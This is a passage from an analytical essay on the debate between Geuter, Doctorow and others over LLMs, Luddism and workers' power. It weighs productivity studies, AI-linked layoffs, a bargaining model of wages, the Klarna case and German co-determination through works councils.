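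Geuter also accused Doctorow of a double standard because Doctorow refuses to open an account on the social network Bluesky. Hong finds the charge precise, but it is only partly fair. In his post, Doctorow objects to terms of service that would bind him permanently, and he plans to join through his own server. That is consistent with his advice to take over a technology and run it on one's own terms. But he does refuse a service because of its conditions, and he gives LLM critics little credit for doing the same.

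Openness was a weak point in Doctorow's defence. Brennan Brown, in *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow*, objected that Ollama is a venture-funded commercial product built on the open source project llama.cpp, and that its makers gave little back and left out required copyright notices for over a year. This illustrates the question Geuter had asked in Vienna about who benefits most from open licences. In his reply to Doctorow, Geuter wrote that turning the open source dial "up to 11" would not stop the apocalypse.

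### Another Luddite

Doctorow (2022) also defends the Luddites. In *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature*, he argues that they were challenging the social relations that governed the machines, and he calls it a libel to use their name for technophobes. He thinks they asked who a technology "does it for and who it does it to", which is the same question as Geuter's "Progress for whom?" Doctorow thinks machine-made textiles were cheaper and often finer, while Geuter thinks they were worse. Doctorow also sees a benefit in machines that require less skill, such as a computer-controlled milling machine that lets someone with little training make precise parts. He thinks this harms workers only if the owners keep most of the gains.

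Doctorow also criticises the AI industry. In *Der umgekehrte Zentaur*, a speech published in translation by the German digital rights group Digitalcourage, Doctorow (2025) describes the "reverse centaur", a person who serves as a machine's appendage. One example is a delivery driver whom AI cameras monitor for looking the wrong way or singing. He says that many AI tools could help the people who use them, but that companies deliberately developed and funded them to produce reverse centaurs. He comes close to calling these tools political artefacts of Winner's first kind.

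By June 2026 the disagreement between Geuter and Doctorow looked narrower still. In *AI and amateurism*, Doctorow writes that the AI bubble is entirely about how AI can "centralize, control and homogenize our lives". Workers had to persuade their bosses to let them use the early web, he writes, whereas bosses now threaten workers who do not use AI enough. But he is enthusiastic about small programs that people make for themselves with AI, such as one a journalist uses to identify planes flying over his house. Geuter agrees with him about most of what the industry does, but not about how to judge a model that runs on somebody's own computer.

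### What Marx said about the Luddites

Hong thinks both of them judge technology on moral grounds, and prefers to start from Marx. In *Capital*, Marx writes that it took workers time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and to attack the form of society instead of the machines. Hong concludes that the Luddites' anger was justified but misdirected, and that people should reclaim LLMs instead of rejecting them. Building a new model from scratch is one way to do this. Licences could also restrict what companies do with other people's work, regulators might force companies to release their models, and public bodies could slowly build their own.

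Marx's account does not fit the Nottinghamshire knitters, who already distinguished between a machine and how it was used. They chose which frames to break by how hosiers used them, and left the others alone. Geuter can use this to defend the Luddites, but it also makes them a poor precedent for rejecting a machine outright.

Engels offers Geuter a better answer. If the steam engine imposes discipline on workers even in a mill they own, changing the owner is not enough. Similarly, an employer could use a public LLM to split jobs into small steps and hire less skilled people, and the staff would lose as much knowledge and bargaining power as they would with a commercial one. Hong's programme would also have to change who makes decisions about the work. But this answer supports only part of Geuter's case, because the harm it describes comes from what the employer does with the model.

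Hong also has a personal reason for wanting LLMs. His first language is Korean, and ordinary machine translation loses the finer points of an essay like Geuter's. Geuter's website apparently feeds garbage to programs that collect text for LLMs, so Hong copied the essay by hand and gave it to an LLM. Any answer to the question "Progress for whom?" has to include readers like Hong. Geuter might not mind this use, since he listed machine translation among AI's real innovations in 2024.

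In the same essay, Geuter asked how anyone was supposed to find new solutions in data from the past. Hong answers with an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The model had no internet access, and its compiler of about 100,000 lines could build the core of the Linux operating system. Geuter should probably drop that doubt, since his argument about power doesn't depend on it.

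Peter Kern made a harsher criticism when he reviewed the German edition of Mueller's book for the left-wing weekly Jungle World, more than two years before Geuter's talk. In *Weberaufstand der Kulturwissenschaft* ("The weavers' revolt of cultural studies"), Kern (2023) quotes Marx as saying that it was a "stupidity" to fight machinery instead of its capitalist use, and accuses Mueller of presenting this stupidity as clever strategy. But in *Capital*, Marx is complaining that bourgeois economists attribute this stupidity to anyone who criticises how capital uses machines, which is much the same insult that Geuter complains about.

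Kern is more convincing on politics. He agrees with Mueller that the purpose of automation is to replace human labour, but he considers the book's contempt for trade unions and their gradual reforms sectarian. The proposal he likes best in the book is a right to repair, which would have to pass the European Parliament. Little of this applies to Geuter, who brought his argument to a statutory chamber of employees and shared the programme with a trade unionist. Kern also says that Mueller treats technology too abstractly and ignores its historical setting. That criticism does apply to a claim about AI in general, because the systems differ greatly, as Geuter himself says.

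### People who cannot afford to refuse

Hähnel doubts that criticism of this kind changes much, however well someone argues it. People have homes, children and pets, and most will use whatever tools they have to when their jobs are at stake. He quotes Ron Jeffries, a retired programmer who thinks LLMs are not a good thing but accepts the choices of colleagues who still need the income. Most people also use the big AI companies' models, and few run a small one on their own laptop. Hähnel therefore recommends very small steps. For example, a programmer could suggest that their company use fewer tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, which would save money and some energy.

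He is probably right about individuals. But the Luddites' livelihoods were at stake too. That was why they acted, and they did so in groups, often with their neighbours' support. An employee who would lose her job by refusing alone may be able to refuse with several hundred others. Geuter was speaking in Bremen to people whose job is to represent employees. When he told them that AI does not even pay, he was also using the kind of argument Hähnel recommends, which a manager might listen to without caring about the politics.

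## Studies and workplace cases on AI and workers

In his talk, Geuter argues that AI at work does not deliver the productivity its makers promise, and that it reduces employees' power whether or not it delivers. He supports the first claim with studies, most of them from 2025, and the second mainly with reasoning and what happened at Klarna.

### The studies Geuter cites

In the largest study, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots looked useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either in any occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 1 percent. Geuter presents this as a sign that AI does little, but pay and hours do not measure output, and users reported saving about 3 percent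 of their time. Geuter, who asks "Progress for whom?", could have made more of the finding that little of this gain reached their wages.

Geuter's best evidence was a trial by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers did 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Geuter reports all this fairly but leaves out the paper's caveat that later models might well speed up the same people on the same work.

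The claim that 95 percent of firms see no return on AI is much weaker. It comes from a 2025 report by researchers at an MIT project, who interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. A sample like that cannot support a percentage for companies in general. A project can also save people time before any return shows up in the accounts.

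Geuter misreads a paper from the optimists' side. In the notes that Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen published, he says OpenAI claimed that 80 percent of jobs were 10 percent "exposed" and 19 percent were half exposed, meaning that AI could automate away that much of each job. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. About 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half. The paper does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and it does not forecast when anyone would adopt the software. Geuter treats saving time on a task as being able to do the job, which is the same inference an employer needs to make to threaten staff.

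He also overstates a scandal. A doctoral student at MIT had reported that scientists at a company discovered 44 percent more new materials with AI. In May 2025 the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Geuter mentions MIT's distrust of the data, then says that in plain terms all the values were invented and rounded. That may be true, but MIT did not say so. Discrediting a paper that found a large benefit also does not show that the benefit is small.

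Geuter's last test is about quality. The Columbia Journalism Review tried out GPT-4o and its competitors and found that their short summaries were acceptable, but longer ones left out facts and included made-up information. Geuter concludes that LLMs are completely unsuitable for research, a broad conclusion to draw from one generation of models.

### What had changed by late 2026

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both margins of error include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants withheld tasks they did not want to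 do without it.

In a METR survey from May 2026, people typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) treats these estimates with caution, and its own staff, who know how wrong the programmers had been in 2025, gave the lowest estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports by giving everyone the same task. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The study compares two models, so it does not measure how people would have done without either.

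METR also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human testers need to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are still improving fast but that their progress is becoming harder to measure. The gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that calls for judgment, and when they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

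In METR's May survey, respondents typically thought that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by less. Some programmers in METR's second experiment also said that they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI, so the time they saved may not match the value they gained.

Geuter can therefore no longer use METR's 2025 trial to argue that AI slows experienced programmers down. His suggestion that AI cannot do the work also no longer holds, at least for programming tasks with a clear test of success. The gap people report between speed and value fits his more careful point that a faster machine takes a long time to benefit a whole business. He made the same point about the power loom. He could also ask who keeps the gain, since a firm that pays faster programmers the same salaries keeps all of it.

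The Danish result may still be right for 2023 and 2024, but some effects on jobs have since become visible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The bank believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. In June it estimated the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month.

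The layoff count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also relies on the reasons companies give for job cuts. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the figures must partly reflect which explanations companies found convenient.

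### How a belief can lower a wage

Geuter's claim about power can hold even if AI works badly, because an employer can gain leverage from software that nobody has installed. In an invented example, not Geuter's own, a worker produces goods worth 100. She and her employer have no alternative to each other and split the money equally, so her wage is 50. Then both come to believe that software would bring in 20 without her. The employer will no longer accept less than 20, so they split the remaining 80 equally. He gets 60 and her wage falls to 40, even if the software is useless.

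If P is what the worker and employer produce together and E is what the employer expects to get without her, her wage is (P − E) / 2. The formula also applies when the AI works. Suppose the worker produces 150 with the software, but the software could bring in 80 on its own. Her wage is then 35, although output has risen by half. If the software could bring in only 20 on its own, she would earn 65. So Geuter is too sweeping when he treats AI as bad for workers whether or not it works. Their position gets worse when AI raises E by more than it raises P.

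A false threat also becomes less effective once an employer tests it. If the employer dismisses the worker and earns only 5 from the software, and both know this when they bargain again, her wage goes back up to 47.50. In practice, people may be slow to learn of the failure, and managers can argue with each new model that this time it will work.

Some evidence suggests that employers act on belief alone. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) ("AI in the world of work"), a newsletter from the German trade union confederation, cites a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives worldwide. Sixty percent had already cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2 percent attributed cuts to AI they had put to use. According to the newsletter, the results mainly reflect countries with weaker labour law than Germany's. Brian Merchant has heard similar accounts from employees. He told Bateman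 and Merchant's listeners that managers can use AI to discourage people from organising or asking for a raise, without having to replace anyone.

The threat may still come true for many people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation, so a year with few layoffs does not prove that employers were bluffing.

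### Klarna and deskilling

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. According to the DGB, Klarna cut its staff by 40 percent and then hired people again because the quality of service had collapsed. Geuter's account is broadly right, but much of the reduction came from not replacing people who quit, and the rehiring that Klarna announced in 2025 began as a small pilot.

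The DGB doesn't report the new staff's wages, so Geuter's question about their pay remains unanswered. But Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that he had an "Uber type of setup" in mind, with people logging in to work from home. Such jobs are rarely as secure as permanent ones. In the example, the wage recovers after a failed test because the same two people bargain again. A company that has let its old staff go can instead negotiate with new hires, who have no earlier terms to defend.

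Deskilling also lowers pay by making workers easier to replace with cheaper people. Merchant describes translators who now mostly correct machine output. Managers can then say that correcting takes less skill than translating and pay less for it. Illustrators and copywriters told him they had lost the most work on material for companies' internal use, where nobody minds if a picture is only 60 or 70 percent as good. However, Merchant asked for stories under the title "AI Killed My Job", so he mostly hears from people for whom it went badly.

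Survey results from Germany are more mixed. The DGB cites a 2024 government study of about 9,800 employees. Those who had increased their use of AI reported more complex tasks and more freedom to decide, but also more pressure and tighter deadlines. Highly qualified people use AI more anyway, so AI may not have caused the difference. In a union survey of more than 13,000 people in IT and telecoms, 65.8 percent said they needed more knowledge and skill because of AI. But 52.6 percent also saw more monitoring of their work, and only 5 percent had a substantial say in how their employer introduced AI. Workers can evidently lose power without losing skill, which Geuter's account does not really allow for.

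Gerst (2026), in *KI im Betrieb* ("AI in the company"), disagrees with Geuter more directly. Gerst, the IG Metall speaker from the Bremen event, questions the old assumption that the history of work is one of employers perfecting their control. He names two authors who hold this view, including David Noble, on whom Geuter relies. Gerst argues that technology never works perfectly, so employees quietly correct the plan, and that the more simple work a company automates, the harder the remaining work becomes. He does not expect most employees to lose control, but expects more pressure, and closer surveillance in some jobs.

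If Gerst is right, E stays low, because the employer still needs someone who can step in when the system fails. But this need protects workers only while they still know how to do the job, and Geuter worries that they will forget. Gerst also cites 96 OECD case studies, in which employees usually needed broader and higher skills and lost skills only in a few cases. The studies date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the effects of relying on an LLM for years.

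### The employer's own dependence

Geuter warns employers that they will be next to lose power, to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The invented example can show why. With the worker and no software, the employer keeps 50. If software alone brings in 80, he should pay at most 30 for it, because at any higher price he would keep more by employing the worker. Once she has gone and nobody else knows the job, he no longer has that option, and a sole supplier could charge him nearly 80.

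Competition between suppliers would keep the price down, as would a model the company can run itself. Suppliers' power is also limited because, according to Gerst's slides, the data that industrial AI needs is not on the internet, and firms such as Siemens are building their own models from technical drawings and robot movements. An office that uses a chatbot for letters and reports has less to bargain with. Its suppliers also have a lot of money to earn back, since companies worldwide will invest more than a trillion dollars in AI in 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

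### What employees can do

Geuter's talk ends with a call to try again and two slogans, neither of which includes practical steps for a works council. The slide doesn't attribute the slogans. The one about bosses is probably Merchant's, and the origin of the one about breaking machines is uncertain.

Gerst proposes something closer to a programme, based on co-determination, the legal right of German employees to a say in certain company decisions through works councils. He argues that a council should first find out where the company uses AI and talk to the people affected. It can then call in experts and negotiate an agreement that covers training, job security and pay. His example is IBM's German holding company, whose agreement leaves final decisions to people, limits performance monitoring and sets up bodies to settle disputes. While a job guarantee in such an agreement lasts, the employer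 cannot do without the worker. The Nottinghamshire knitters tried to make themselves just as necessary when they broke a frame so that nobody else could work on it.

The DGB cites ifo Institute research that found works councils protected jobs and wages when companies introduced robots. Three years later, earnings were 10 percent higher in companies with a council. This is encouraging, but findings about factory robots may not apply to chatbots, and companies with councils may differ from the rest in other ways.

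Co-determination also has gaps. Gerst says councils are short of time and expertise, and companies introduce many systems at once. The law does not list AI itself among the matters on which a council has a say, so councils have to rely on their rights over monitoring technology and their right to information. The DGB wants councils to be able to force an agreement on how a company introduces AI, starting before the company buys anything. In January, Gerst told his audience that employers would have to inform staff before using high-risk AI from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July.

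Where there are no works councils, unions have to win such rules in contract negotiations. In *The Luddite Lab Resource Hub*, the sociologist Alex Hanna describes a project to help them with case studies, strategies and training on automation. Hanna uses the Luddites' name and speaks openly of resisting automation, whereas Gerst wants to shape technical progress and says that we cannot do without it and do not want to. Yet both would have employees negotiate over particular systems. Geuter's verdict on AI as a political artefact suggests refusing it altogether, but he does not explain how a works council could do that.

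Schneider's doubts about building resistance to the big technology companies around the Luddites have some merit here. Gerst's slides set out a whole programme without mentioning the Luddites. Their story helps Geuter explain that people can object to how an employer uses a machine without fearing machines, but it is little help in deciding what to put in an agreement.

The Luddites are an especially poor guide for people not yet in the trade, because they defended those who already belonged to it, partly by keeping others out. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. An agreement that protects existing staff does not help applicants the company never hires, unless the council also negotiates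 how many trainees and beginners the company takes on.
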